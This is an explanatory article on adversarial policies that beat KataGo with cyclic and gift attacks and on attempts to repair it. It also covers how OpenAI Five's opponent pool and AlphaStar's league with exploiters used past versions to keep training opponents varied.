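When the researchers repeated the attack on the patched program, they found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of connected stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring and captures it. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo gets many chances to save the ring and takes none of them. Its network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often until one move before the capture.

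This *cyclic attack* works even when KataGo searches far more than it needs to beat any human. The table gives the results against KataGo's newest network at the time, without the rule about passing. A visit is one simulation of the tree search, and the adversary always used 600 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
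| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last figure comes from only 50 games, so its margin of error is about 12 percentage points. Even so, search clearly helps KataGo but does not make it safe from attack. At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. Because the network also misjudges the positions the search reaches, looking further ahead mostly produces more wrong evaluations.

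Training the adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100, about 14% of the computing power used to train its victim, KataGo. Amateurs beat the adversary, even though it beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. Wang and colleagues set out to find such a cycle, because without one they might only have trained a stronger program than KataGo.

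### Other programs and a human attacker

The same adversary, with no further training, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but both programs are superhuman, and amateurs can beat this adversary. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves, while Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo repeatedly played different ones.

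People adapted better. Kellin Pelrine, a coauthor and strong Go player, learned to carry out the attack without a computer by studying the adversary's games. On a public Go server, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program that other people ran. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt, a program from the Chinese company Tencent. Since the same attack works against several independently trained programs, the flaw can't be an accident of one set of parameters.

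### Why self-play had missed it

Wu's explanation starts with a rule of thumb for eyes. If the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to an eye, the eye is usually false, meaning that the opponent can eventually force its owner to fill it. The rule fails for a group that loops back on itself, because the stones around the eye also connect around the loop. Go players call one such shape the two-headed dragon. People misjudge it at first too, Wu says, but usually understand it soon after someone explains it. Such shapes are very rare in KataGo's training games, so the network misjudges them by applying what it learned from ordinary groups.

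Training on self-play games does little to correct such an error. Suppose a ring decides one self-play game in 100,000. A network that misjudged every ring would then be wrong about 0.001% of its games, so learning to judge rings correctly would barely reduce the average error that training minimizes. The adversary, however, can steer almost every game toward a ring.

Both sides in KataGo's self-play use the same network, so they also share the mistake. To exploit it, one side would have to aim for a position that the network rates as nearly lost. Tree search gives few visits to moves that seem to lead there, and exploration noise rarely generates a long series of them, so self-play rarely produces a game that would correct the mistake.

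This weakness is different from strategy cycling and forgetting. The attack doesn't show that KataGo once handled rings well and then lost the skill, or that its training kept returning to an old style. An opponent pool would probably not have exposed the weakness, because a pool only preserves problems that earlier versions posed. Those versions also learned from self-play and had no more reason than the newest one to surround a ring.

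One result complicates this argument. The adversary that beat the newest network also did well against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one. The early version may have played too differently for the attack to work. This seems more likely than KataGo having judged rings correctly early on and later forgotten how, because an attack trained on the early version also failed against the later ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that different checkpoints have their own weaknesses. Even if the early version understood rings, practice against it would have helped only if it also attacked rings. Nobody in this study trained KataGo with a pool, so the argument rests on how self-play works and not on a measurement.

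### Repairing KataGo with new starting positions

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to fix the weakness by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Online players kept finding other versions of the attack, and as the developers added these, the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. The reward stayed the same and KataGo still played both sides, but it now regularly had to deal with rings.

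Wu had already seen how much the starting position can matter in training. Problem 120 of the *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s, is a whole-board position with a huge group of stones that looks capturable but isn't. Wu told Go Magic that a program trained on normal games is "basically hopeless" at it. He trained a network for a week on games that all began from that position. About halfway through, the network started to produce promising moves that he hadn't seen in earlier analyses of the problem.

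The new starting positions worked well against the attack that had prompted them. After several months, a network from May 2023 beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, for about half as long as its original training, it began to win again with a slightly different ring.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) extended this work by attacking networks that had more than twice as much of this special training. The table combines both groups' results. The figure for 65,536 visits against the December 2023 network comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, where several of the researchers worked.

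| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | New cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

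The *gift attack* exploits superko rather than a ring of stones. Superko is a rule in many versions of Go that forbids any move that would recreate an earlier board position. In this attack, KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back, but superko forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead survives. The mistake is odd, because KataGo trained with superko rules and its network receives a list of the moves they forbid. Tseng and colleagues found the attack by starting from an early version of the adversary that hadn't yet learned to use rings. Training the new adversary took 6% as much computing power as training its victim. KataGo was using 512 visits, well above the 64 that they estimate it needs for superhuman play, though the gift attack weakens faster than the cyclic ones as KataGo searches more.

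In February 2024, the developers added positions from the gift attack and the latest cyclic attack to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues retrained an adversary again, and it beat the May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring. Training on hand-written positions taught KataGo to handle the rings in those positions and many similar ones, but not rings in general. It also made attacks take more compute, and no later attack's win rate at high search comes close to the first attack's 97.3%.

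### Repairing it with new opponents

Tseng and colleagues also tried to repair KataGo by training it against adversaries. They took the network that Wang and colleagues had first attacked and trained it in nine rounds. In each round, the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary and the rest against itself, until its results stopped improving. An adversary then trained against the new defender. The adversary finds the positions, so nobody has to write them by hand. AlphaStar's league also trains exploiters alongside the main agent.

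Strategies didn't cycle over the rounds of training. With at least 16 visits per move, each defender could typically beat the adversary it had trained against and all the earlier ones. Tseng and colleagues attribute the defenders' success against earlier adversaries to their replay window, which was large enough to hold games from every round. The adversaries could also beat earlier defenders, even though their own window held only recent games.

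Even so, the ninth adversary won 42% of its games against the ninth defender at 65,536 visits, with 26% of the defender's computing power. The researchers then trained a separate adversary that had never played the first eight defenders. It used less than 5% of the ninth defender's computing power and won 81% of games at 512 visits, though only 4% at 4,096. It used yet another kind of ring. To a human, the variations look minor and are about equally easy to answer.

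In this experiment, the defenders kept what they had learned, so they made what Miconi and Channon call historical progress, but they didn't learn to defend against attacks that had not yet appeared. Designers might hope to get both benefits from a varied set of opponents. The defenders may have failed against new attacks partly because they saw little variety, since every adversary in the nine rounds descended from the previous one and used rings. More rounds would have needed a lot of computing power, because training the adversaries took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

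### Network design or self-play?

Wu had suggested that the weakness might come from the network's design. KataGo used a *convolutional* network, in which each layer combines information from neighboring points. Such a network might learn a local test for whether a group is alive, and that test might fail on large rings. To check this, Tseng and colleagues used self-play to train a Go program from scratch with a *vision transformer*, whose layers can relate any two points on the board directly. They estimated that it reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. But an adversary retrained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% at 512 visits.

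Tseng and colleagues conclude that the convolutional design isn't the cause and that self-play is a likely remaining candidate. They suggest that a program that only plays an equally strong copy of itself may explore too little and settle on a way of judging groups that fails when they form rings.

A later experiment casts doubt on part of this explanation. In 2025, Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, trained two networks to imitate a million games between strong human players, without any self-play. They had each network play 720 games against the original adversary, from openings that already contained a ring. The attack beat the purely convolutional network in 70.44% of the games. So a program can have this weakness without self-play training, probably because rings are rare in human games too. These networks were small, and the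 test didn't check whether the adversary could have led them into a ring from an empty board. Still, self-play now looks like one of several ways to produce training games with few rings, rather than the root of the problem.

The other network, which mixed convolutional and transformer layers, lost to the attack in only 23.91% of the games. Network design therefore seems to matter somewhat, but Ju and colleagues didn't train a fresh adversary against the new network, and fresh adversaries defeated every earlier repair. They also measured how accurately each network evaluated the stones in the rings. Rating every stone as a toss-up would give an average squared error of 1, and being confidently wrong about every stone would give 4. The convolutional network's error was 2.58 and the mixed network's was 1.07, so the mixed network was more accurate but still slightly worse than if it had rated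 every stone as a toss-up.

### Does it matter that KataGo can lose?

One could reply that every program of this size has weaknesses. Wang and colleagues accept this, since perfect play in Go is out of reach. They also gave the adversary large advantages. It could practice without limit against an opponent that never changed, and it could look up how that opponent's network would respond. A human champion would probably lose too if a rival could replay the same game a million times against a copy of the champion who never learned. The adversary's training used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's, which is about six years of work for a single chip.

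The reply explains why a weakness exists, but not why a human can exploit it without a computer or why a novice can learn to defend against it. Tseng and colleagues therefore ask that a robust program not make game-losing blunders that a human would avoid, and that beating it require a large amount of computing power. It doesn't have to be unbeatable. KataGo and all the repaired versions they tested failed the first requirement, and the adversaries needed only a fraction of the defenders' training.

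KataGo is clearly strong against ordinary opponents. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one, but he started each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points, as the Go teacher Nate Morse explains to Lantz in *go lives*. The organizers had also turned down the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively in handicap games. By Morse's account, Shin won through accurate reading and a long corner sequence he had memorized, and Morse doesn't mention any rings. KataGo can therefore be far stronger than the best human on even terms and still lose to a player that amateurs beat, because a win rate against strong players doesn't measure its worst-case result.

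People disagree about whether to call such a program superhuman. One forum discussion of the attack is titled *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. A commenter there raised the more useful question of whether KataGo has just "one or two bugs" that further training could remove, or so many errors that a new adversary can always find another. The later attacks point toward the second possibility, though most were variations on the ring, and the gift attack is the only clear exception.

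In March 2026, Wu said that KataGo correctly judged the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the issue was "still unsolved" as a research problem. Fights can differ in how many groups are involved, how many empty points surround them and how large their eyes are, and Wu expects that some combination will always be missing from the training data.

According to KataGo's website, its first official release with transformer support came out in July 2026, and self-play began switching to transformer networks in late August. The maintainers reported in September that training was going well, although they suspected that a training problem was keeping the new networks from reaching full strength. All the attacks described here targeted earlier networks. The results of Ju and colleagues give some reason to hope that KataGo's transformer networks evaluate rings better, but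 the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained still lost to a new adversary.

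## How OpenAI Five used its past versions

From June 2018 to April 2019, OpenAI trained OpenAI Five to play the video game Dota 2. It played against itself and, like AlphaGo, against a pool of its past versions, whereas KataGo practiced only against itself. OpenAI Five never used tree search, so it couldn't look ahead to work out how to counter an old strategy. It had to learn this from games in which an opponent used that strategy.

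In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one *hero* with its own abilities and collects gold to buy items that make it stronger. Small computer-controlled soldiers called *creeps* march toward the enemy base along three paths, or *lanes*. A team sees only the area around its own units and buildings. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports that a game lasts about 45 minutes and that OpenAI Five made about 20,000 decisions per game, choosing each time among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions. Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes. The program could play only 17 of the game's 117 heroes.

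The theorem that guarantees an optimal strategy without randomizing in Go and chess doesn't apply to Dota 2, because the players act at the same time and much of the map is hidden. For example, a team that gathers for an early attack has to guess what its opponents are doing out of sight.

### Strategy collapse

When OpenAI (2018) introduced OpenAI Five, it said the program played 80% of its training games against itself and 20% against its past versions to avoid "strategy collapse". Berner and colleagues later defined this as an agent forgetting how to play against a wide variety of opponents because it needs only a narrow set of strategies to defeat its immediate predecessor. Their definition describes forgetting rather than cycling, though they also cite Balduzzi and colleagues on cyclic strategies.

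OpenAI compares its method to fictitious play, except that it deployed the latest policy rather than an average. AlphaGo had picked every opponent at random from a pool of at most about 20 past versions. OpenAI Five played past versions in only a fifth of its games, but it drew them from a pool of thousands and more often picked those that were still hard to beat.

### How the system picked an old version

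Each stored copy i has a quality score qᵢ. Berner and colleagues describe three rules:

1. Every 10 iterations of training, the system adds a copy of the current agent to the pool and gives it the highest score that any copy in the pool has. An iteration took about a minute.
2. For a game against the pool, the system picks copy i with probability pᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / Σ exp(qⱼ), where the sum runs over all the copies. A copy whose score is one point lower than another's is therefore about 37% as likely to play.
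3. If the current agent wins, the system lowers the copy's score by 0.01 / (N pᵢ), where N is the number of copies in the pool. If the old copy wins, its score stays the same.

The training run had passed 220,000 iterations by April 2019, so the pool would have held about 22,000 copies if OpenAI never deleted any.

The division by pᵢ matters most because it offsets differences in how often copies are picked. Suppose the pool has 100 copies, and the system picks copy A with a probability of 0.01 and copy B with a probability of 0.001. A defeat lowers A's score by 0.01 / (100 × 0.01) = 0.01 points and B's by 0.01 / (100 × 0.001) = 0.1 points. B loses ten times as many points per defeat but plays a tenth as often, so if the current agent always beats both, each can expect to lose one point over 10,000 games against the pool.

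The same thing happens with any probabilities. If the current agent beats copy i in a fraction wᵢ of their games, the expected change in qᵢ per game against the pool is

pᵢ × wᵢ × (−0.01 / (N pᵢ)) = −0.01 wᵢ / N

The pᵢ cancels out, so how fast a copy's score falls depends only on the agent's win rate against it, not on how often the two play. If the agent beats A 95% of the time and B 60% of the time, A's score falls by 0.95 points over 10,000 games and B's by 0.60. B's chance of being chosen, relative to A's, rises by a factor of 1.4. Over 100,000 games at the same win rates, it would rise by a factor of 33.

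The division lets the gap between A and B keep growing for as long as one is harder for the agent to beat. Without it, an opponent that played often would lose points quickly for that reason alone. The system would settle at probabilities proportional to 1/wᵢ, so it would pick B only about 1.6 times as often as A, however long training went on.

### A gambler looking for strong opponents

Berner and colleagues don't explain why they divide by pᵢ, but their rule closely resembles Exp3, a standard algorithm for *bandit* problems. In such a problem, a gambler repeatedly chooses one of several slot machines and sees only what that machine pays. Exp3 chooses machines with probabilities that depend exponentially on their estimated total payoffs. It divides each observed result by the probability of having chosen that machine, to correct for trying some machines less often than others. In OpenAI's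 rule, the past versions correspond to the machines, and a past version's loss to the current agent corresponds to a machine paying nothing.

Exp3 is proven to let a gambler do nearly as well on average, in the long run, as someone who always played the single best slot machine. Here the best machine would be the past version that beats the current agent most often. The proof doesn't carry over directly because it assumes a fixed set of machines, while OpenAI kept adding new versions. It also concerns finding the hardest opponent, which isn't the same as keeping up a defense against many different ones. AlphaStar's prioritized fictitious self-play similarly favors opponents that still beat the current agent.

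The rule can be slow to catch forgetting. An old copy's score never rises, even when it wins, so if the agent forgets how to beat that copy, the copy becomes more likely to play only as the others lose points. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 copies and an old one has fallen five points behind the leaders, which makes it less than 1% as likely to play as any of them. The agent then completely forgets how to beat it, while still winning half its games against the leaders. The gap closes by 0.01 × 0.5 / 10,000 points per game, so catching up would take 10 million games against the pool. OpenAI Five played about 250 years of Dota a day on average. At 45 minutes a game, that makes about 580,000 games a day against past versions, so the old copy would need about 17 days to catch up.

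Old copies also became weaker in a way that no score could correct. OpenAI changed the network or the game more than twenty times during training, using a set of techniques it called *surgery* to carry over the learned parameters. It had to convert every stored copy each time, and Berner and colleagues warn that a copy whose behavior changed in the process would "forever play worse". Even a perfectly converted copy had to play versions of Dota it had never trained on. A past version could therefore lose because the game had changed, rather than because the current agent could still counter its strategy.

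### What the opponent distribution shows

Berner and colleagues plot the probability of choosing each past version as an opponent at several points early in training. When the agent was improving quickly, the probabilities fell steeply with age, because the agent soon beat older versions nearly every time. Later the probabilities were spread more evenly across many more past versions, which the researchers take as a sign that progress had slowed after a warm-up period.

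That is probably right, but the rule itself would cause some of the flattening. The number of copies, N, appears in the denominator of the expected change, so scores fall more slowly as the pool grows. Even an agent that improved at a constant rate would therefore face a wider range of past versions.

If the agent had forgotten how to beat a particular old strategy, the versions that used it should eventually have formed a bump in the plot. The researchers don't mention one. However, the plot covers only early training and shows how often versions played, not how often they won.

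### Other sources of variety

OpenAI also randomized training games to prevent narrow play, which may have mattered more than using past versions. It reports that in March 2017 its first agent, which played a simpler one-against-one form of the game, beat scripted bots but got confused against humans. The developers then randomized the units' health, speed and starting level during training, and the agent began beating humans. Later, one test player kept beating the one-against-one bot until the developers increased the randomization, and then started to lose. These are anecdotes rather than controlled experiments, but OpenAI has published nothing comparable about the effect of its past versions.

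OpenAI Five kept these randomized starting conditions and added others. Every training game used two random teams from the pool of 17 heroes, which allows about 4.9 million matchups. A script chose each hero's purchases and, in training, randomly added and removed some items, so the network faced opponents with unusual equipment. The script drew the additions from items people usually buy for that hero. According to Berner and colleagues, this was the only part of the system that relied on data from human games.

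The developers also randomized the health of Roshan, a powerful neutral monster that gives a valuable reward to the team that kills it. Early agents always lost to Roshan and learned to avoid it, and they would have kept avoiding it even once they were strong enough to win. With Roshan's health set at random between zero and its full value, agents sometimes found it easy to kill. An opponent pool probably would not have fixed this problem, because the older versions avoided Roshan too.

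The developers also noticed that all five heroes tended to stay together in one lane and fight whoever came. This brought quick rewards but gave up the resources in the other two lanes. They introduced *lane assignments*, which gave each hero a random set of lanes and penalized it for leaving them. When they later compared training with and without lane assignments, they found that the assignments had little benefit.

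### Winning and the reward

Berner and colleagues state that their goal is a policy that maximizes the probability of beating professional human players, but no humans took part in the training games. Training also used a *shaped reward*, which gave points not only for winning but for things that players generally consider good, such as gaining gold and destroying buildings.

The developers chose the reward weights at the start of the project from their knowledge of the game. Winning earned each hero 5 points, and destroying an enemy barracks earned 6. A hero lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.006 for each unit of gold. All rewards except the one for winning shrank by 40% every 10 minutes, because heroes become so powerful that the late game would otherwise have dominated the total. After 30 minutes, a barracks was worth only about 1.3 points, while a win was still worth 5. The system then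 subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, which made the training game zero-sum in points rather than in wins.

A setting called *team spirit* determined how much each hero shared in its teammates' rewards. OpenAI raised it from 0.3 to 1 during the run, so the early agents played partly for themselves. When those agents later served as opponents, they used strategies learned under a somewhat different reward.

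While debugging, a team member accidentally found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made it win about 55% of its games against the unmodified version. Although the modified network won more often, its shaped reward was about the same, which the researchers think is why training had never found the improvement.

The researchers still had good reason to shape the reward. In a small experiment that rewarded only winning and losing, the agent learned much more slowly, although it eventually beat a scripted bot consistently. From watching its games, they thought it played the opening less well but had learned to coordinate fights near the end.

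Training without humans visibly affected OpenAI Five's strategy. During its public trial in April 2019, a Reddit user asked the developers whether the bots could learn ways to win other than attacking with all five heroes together. A developer replied that their strategies were more varied than that, and that OpenAI Five coordinates fights so well that its five-hero attack is far more dangerous than a human team's. But because it "only plays vs itself", he said, it greatly underestimates how well the attack works against people. Its training opponents were always other versions of OpenAI Five, which defended with the same coordination.

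### From the 2018 losses to the win over OG

OpenAI Five lost five games to strong human teams in August 2018 and none in the later matches that Berner and colleagues list. The table gives the length of each game in minutes.

| Date | Opponent | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 5, 2018 | Commentators and former professionals | 22, 25 | 36 |
| August 9, 2018 | Team Secret | 17 | 49, 39 |
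| August 22–23, 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars | None | 52, 46 |
| October 5, 2018 | Team Lithium | 49, 48, 32 | None |
| January 16, 2019 | SG Esports | 24, 25, 28, 26 | None |
| February 1, 2019 | Alliance | 17, 32, 28 | None |
| April 13, 2019 | OG | 38, 21 | None |

The audience had chosen the program's heroes in the first loss. The two losses in late August took place on stage at The International, the game's world championship. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) says that the program had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. Six days earlier, its developers had begun training it under a new rule that gave each team a single, vulnerable courier to deliver items. Under the old rule, every hero had an invulnerable courier, which let the program attack almost constantly. OpenAI didn't think the change caused the losses.

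In August 2018, the program won only short games and lost only longer ones. This fits Berner and colleagues' description of its early style, which relied on large fights and had "no way to recover from falling behind". Training against itself may have hidden this weakness, because two teams that both fight early seldom produce slow games like the ones it lost to humans. By October it could win games of almost 50 minutes, though their length doesn't show whether the program had ever been behind.

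OG had won The International in 2018, but by the April match it was no longer the consensus best team, and one ranking had it eleventh (Irpan, 2019). gwern, who followed the match on Reddit, noted that OG never put the program far enough behind to show whether it still played badly when losing. Hero selection also helped OpenAI Five. OG's players were used to choosing from 117 heroes, but the match allowed only 17. OpenAI had computed the program's predicted chance of winning for every possible matchup, and in the first game the prediction rose from 53% to 65% after OG's first choice.

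OpenAI (2019) credits the improvement to eight times as much training. It reports that the version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the version from The International, although those games used the newest edition of Dota, which the older version hadn't trained on. OpenAI got much better results without changing the share of games against past versions, which suggests the 2018 defeats didn't come from a limit built into the method.

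### Three days against the public

Two wins over one team are little evidence about a program's weak points. Irpan quotes an interview in which OG's Johan Sundstein, who plays as N0tail, said his team would win "very very reliably" if it could play 50 games. Irpan expected the public to find a trick strategy, because visitors to The International in 2017 had found several against an older version of the one-on-one bot, which had beaten professionals.

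OpenAI tested this with Arena, which let anyone play against OpenAI Five from April 18 to 21, 2019. The program didn't learn from these games, so a team could repeat whatever had worked. Berner and colleagues report that it played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total.

The researchers counted abandoned games as wins, and those made up 3,140 of OpenAI Five's 7,215 victories. Some teams left as soon as they had seen the heroes. Without the abandoned games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%, so counting them as wins hardly changes its win rate.

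However, an average over thousands of teams gives little information about the best strategy against the program. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that one team won ten games, almost a quarter of the program's losses. According to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, teams that won at least once won 24% of their games. The 24% leaves out equally good teams that happened to lose every game, but it is still far above the 0.6% for all teams.

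ONE Esports describes how the most successful team won ten games in a row. Its players used *split-pushing*, which means attacking in separate lanes and avoiding large fights. They killed the program's creeps before the creeps reached the team's base, because buildings are much harder to destroy when no creeps are nearby. They used invisibility to escape ambushes and attack buildings, and bought items that do extra damage to buildings. Once they exposed the Ancient, the program was slow to defend it.

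Split-pushing exploits OpenAI Five's preference for group fights, which its developers noticed in training. The past versions shared that preference, so the current agent would seldom have faced good split-pushing when playing against them. KataGo's ring weakness persisted for a similar reason. The restricted hero pool may also have protected OpenAI Five. A commenter in gwern's discussion noted that it excluded the mobile heroes best at split-pushing.

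Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, emphasized that nobody had found an exploit that was easy to carry out. The results support him, since the first human victory came only after 459 games and the winning players had an average rating of 6,500, according to GamesBeat, well above ordinary players. Brockman also said that the program could learn to deal with invisibility through further training, but that training couldn't fix its scripted parts.

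Arena was a much easier test than the one KataGo later failed, because the human teams had only three days and no access to the network. Arena's results show that skilled people could exploit OpenAI Five, but they don't show how badly it would do in the worst case, because Berner and colleagues don't report training an opponent specifically to beat it.

### Rerun

In May 2019, OpenAI started training a new agent, called *Rerun*, from random parameters. It used the final versions of the game and the network from the beginning, so it needed no surgery. After two months and about 20% of the computing power that OpenAI Five had used, Rerun was winning more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. OpenAI then stopped the run, although Rerun was still improving.

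After ten months of training, OpenAI Five was therefore still far from the best policy its method could find. Part of Rerun's advantage may come from training only on a version of Dota that OpenAI Five had trained on for less than three weeks. Berner and colleagues also conclude that an agent trained through repeated surgery had leveled off at a lower skill than one trained from scratch.

A high win rate against one opponent doesn't establish general strength, as the attack on KataGo showed. Rerun's win rate against OpenAI Five is less suspect, because Rerun never trained against OpenAI Five and so couldn't have learned to exploit its particular mistakes. But the researchers report no matches between Rerun and humans, so nobody knows whether it would have handled split-pushing better.

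During Rerun, when the game included an item called Divine Rapier, agents could also enter a "negative feedback loop" in which they became worse against a fixed set of opponents. Progress resumed when the researchers banned the item. A hero that dies drops its Rapier, and enemies can pick it up, so the researchers suspect that the item made rewards too erratic to learn from. Playing against past versions and randomizing games did not prevent this decline, which had no obvious connection to strategy cycling.

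### What OpenAI didn't measure

Nobody has published a comparison of OpenAI Five's training with and without past opponents. Berner and colleagues ran such comparisons for several other choices, including lane assignments, the number of heroes and the amount of data per update. But their table of settings lists the same share of games against past versions, 20%, for OpenAI Five, Rerun and the standard version of the smaller experiments. Playing past versions may have prevented strategy collapse, or randomizing the heroes, items and starting conditions may have been enough to prevent it.

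OpenAI Five's ratings can't show whether it forgot how to counter old strategies. OpenAI rated each new version with TrueSkill, a system similar to Elo, by having it play 750 games against members of a fixed set of 83 reference agents, most of them earlier versions of OpenAI Five. To avoid one-sided games, the system tried to choose only reference agents within 10 points of the new version, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the version that beat OG scores 254. A version rated 250 would therefore rarely play one rated below 240. If it had forgotten how to counter a strategy it last faced when it was rated 150, its rating would probably not have changed.

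One developer's remark hints at such a loss. In nadipity's question session, someone asked about *wards*, items that reveal part of the map, because the bots sometimes placed four in the same spot. The developer was "pretty sure" that the program had used wards much better in August 2018 than in April 2019, and didn't know why. It may have forgotten the skill because its opponents didn't punish bad wards. But a script decided when the heroes bought wards, and another developer suspected that the bots were dropping wards just to make room for better items. OpenAI published no measurements of the skill over time that could distinguish between these explanations.

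## How AlphaStar's league works

AlphaStar trained against versions of itself and against opponents that DeepMind trained specifically to beat it, whereas OpenAI Five trained only against versions of itself. AlphaStar's opponents came from a *league*, a population of learners and stored checkpoints in which different learners play different mixtures of opponents.

### Why StarCraft II invites cycles

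Each player starts with a base and a dozen workers. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on buildings, fighting units and research. A player with no buildings left loses. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), each with its own units. A game takes about ten minutes, and both players act continuously.

Most units are strong against some units and weak against others. DeepMind illustrates this with three Protoss units, the Void Ray, the Stalker and the Immortal, which beat one another as in rock, paper, scissors. Void Rays beat Immortals, for example, because Void Rays fly and Immortals can't shoot at flying units. Switching to a better unit takes time, because the player may first have to construct the buildings that produce it. Players also see only what is near their own units and buildings, so they often commit to an army before they know what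 they will face.

Once a learner has dropped a strategy, it may be very hard to find again. In a 2020 thesis, David Choi, one of AlphaStar's lead developers, gives the example of the Banshee, a Terran aircraft that can turn invisible. To use it against an opponent with poor defenses, a player has to scout, put up several buildings, produce the Banshee, research the cloak, and then attack and retreat at the right times. A player who leaves out any step does worse than one who never tries, so the strategy must "either be discovered at once or not at all". Random exploration would almost never produce the whole sequence.

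A learner can also drop strategies that work. According to DeepMind, some strategies are easier to improve than others, so ordinary reinforcement learning concentrates on the easier ones. The others then seem less and less effective, so the learner practices them even less.

### The demonstration league

The version of AlphaStar that DeepMind presented in January 2019 came from an earlier and looser league. It played only Protoss against Protoss, on one map, and trained for 14 days. DeepMind started with agents that imitated human players, then repeatedly froze existing competitors and branched new ones from them. Each competitor had its own learning objective, which could change during training. One might have to beat a single rival, while another had to beat a range of rivals and also build many units of a certain type.

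Early competitors favored risky surprise attacks with Photon Cannons (defensive buildings) or Dark Templars (invisible soldiers). Later competitors gave these up for strategies such as building extra workers to strengthen their economy.

At the end, DeepMind computed a Nash equilibrium among the competitors and drew its agents for the matches against professionals from that mixture, rather than picking a single best agent. It used no agent twice. According to the news report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, one agent built large numbers of Disruptors and others relied on Stalkers.

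Deploying a mixture of agents fits the theory behind fictitious play, but each agent may still have an obvious weakness that a human could exploit after a few games against it. DeepMind wanted one network per race for the final version, so each network had to learn all the defenses.

### Twelve learners

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the league that produced this final version. The league had 12 learners of three kinds, with four learners for each race. From time to time, a frozen copy of a learner was added to the league. The paper calls each such copy a *player*. The learner then either continued training or was reset to the network that imitated humans.

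| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 (one per race) | 3 (one per race) | 6 (two per race) |
| Opponents | Current main agents and all stored players | Current main agents, or their stored copies | All stored players |
| When the league stores a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After it beats all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After it beats all players in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
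| Reset after storing | Never | Always | 25% of the time |

The league ran for 44 days and stored almost 900 players. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calculates from these figures that each main agent contributed about 86 players, or one every 12 hours, assuming that the exploiters always ran until the time limit. Each learner used 32 of Google's TPU chips and played 16,000 games at once. DeepMind meant to deploy only the three main agents, so three quarters of the chips trained programs meant to improve the main agents.

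DeepMind describes the league's key insight as "playing to win is insufficient". It compares the exploiters to a friend who helps someone improve at StarCraft. The friend practices whatever strategy exposes the other player's flaws, rather than trying to become good against everybody.

The phrase is slightly misleading, because the exploiters do play to win, and their reward still depends on the result of the game. Vinyals and colleagues write that the three kinds of learner differ only in whom they play, when the league stores them and how often it resets them. The exploiters expose flaws because DeepMind restricts their opponents, not because they are rewarded for finding flaws.

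### Prioritized fictitious self-play

DeepMind found that playing against an even mixture of all past versions, as in fictitious play, was not enough to produce strong agents. Many of those games teach the learner little because it already wins nearly all of them. Vinyals and colleagues therefore introduced *prioritized fictitious self-play* (PFSP), which chooses opponents according to how well the learner does against them. If x_B is learner A's probability of beating stored player B, then A meets B with probability

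P(B) = f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where the sum runs over all the candidates C, and f is one of two weightings:

- f(x) = (1 − x)^p favors the opponents that beat the learner most often. A larger p makes the preference stronger.
- f(x) = x(1 − x) favors opponents at about the learner's own level.

Suppose the pool holds three players, and the learner beats them in 95%, 70% and 30% of games. With p = 2, the first weighting gives them weights of 0.05² = 0.0025, 0.30² = 0.09 and 0.70² = 0.49. Dividing each weight by their total, 0.5825, gives the shares in the table.

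| Weighting | Opponent beaten 95% of the time | 70% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
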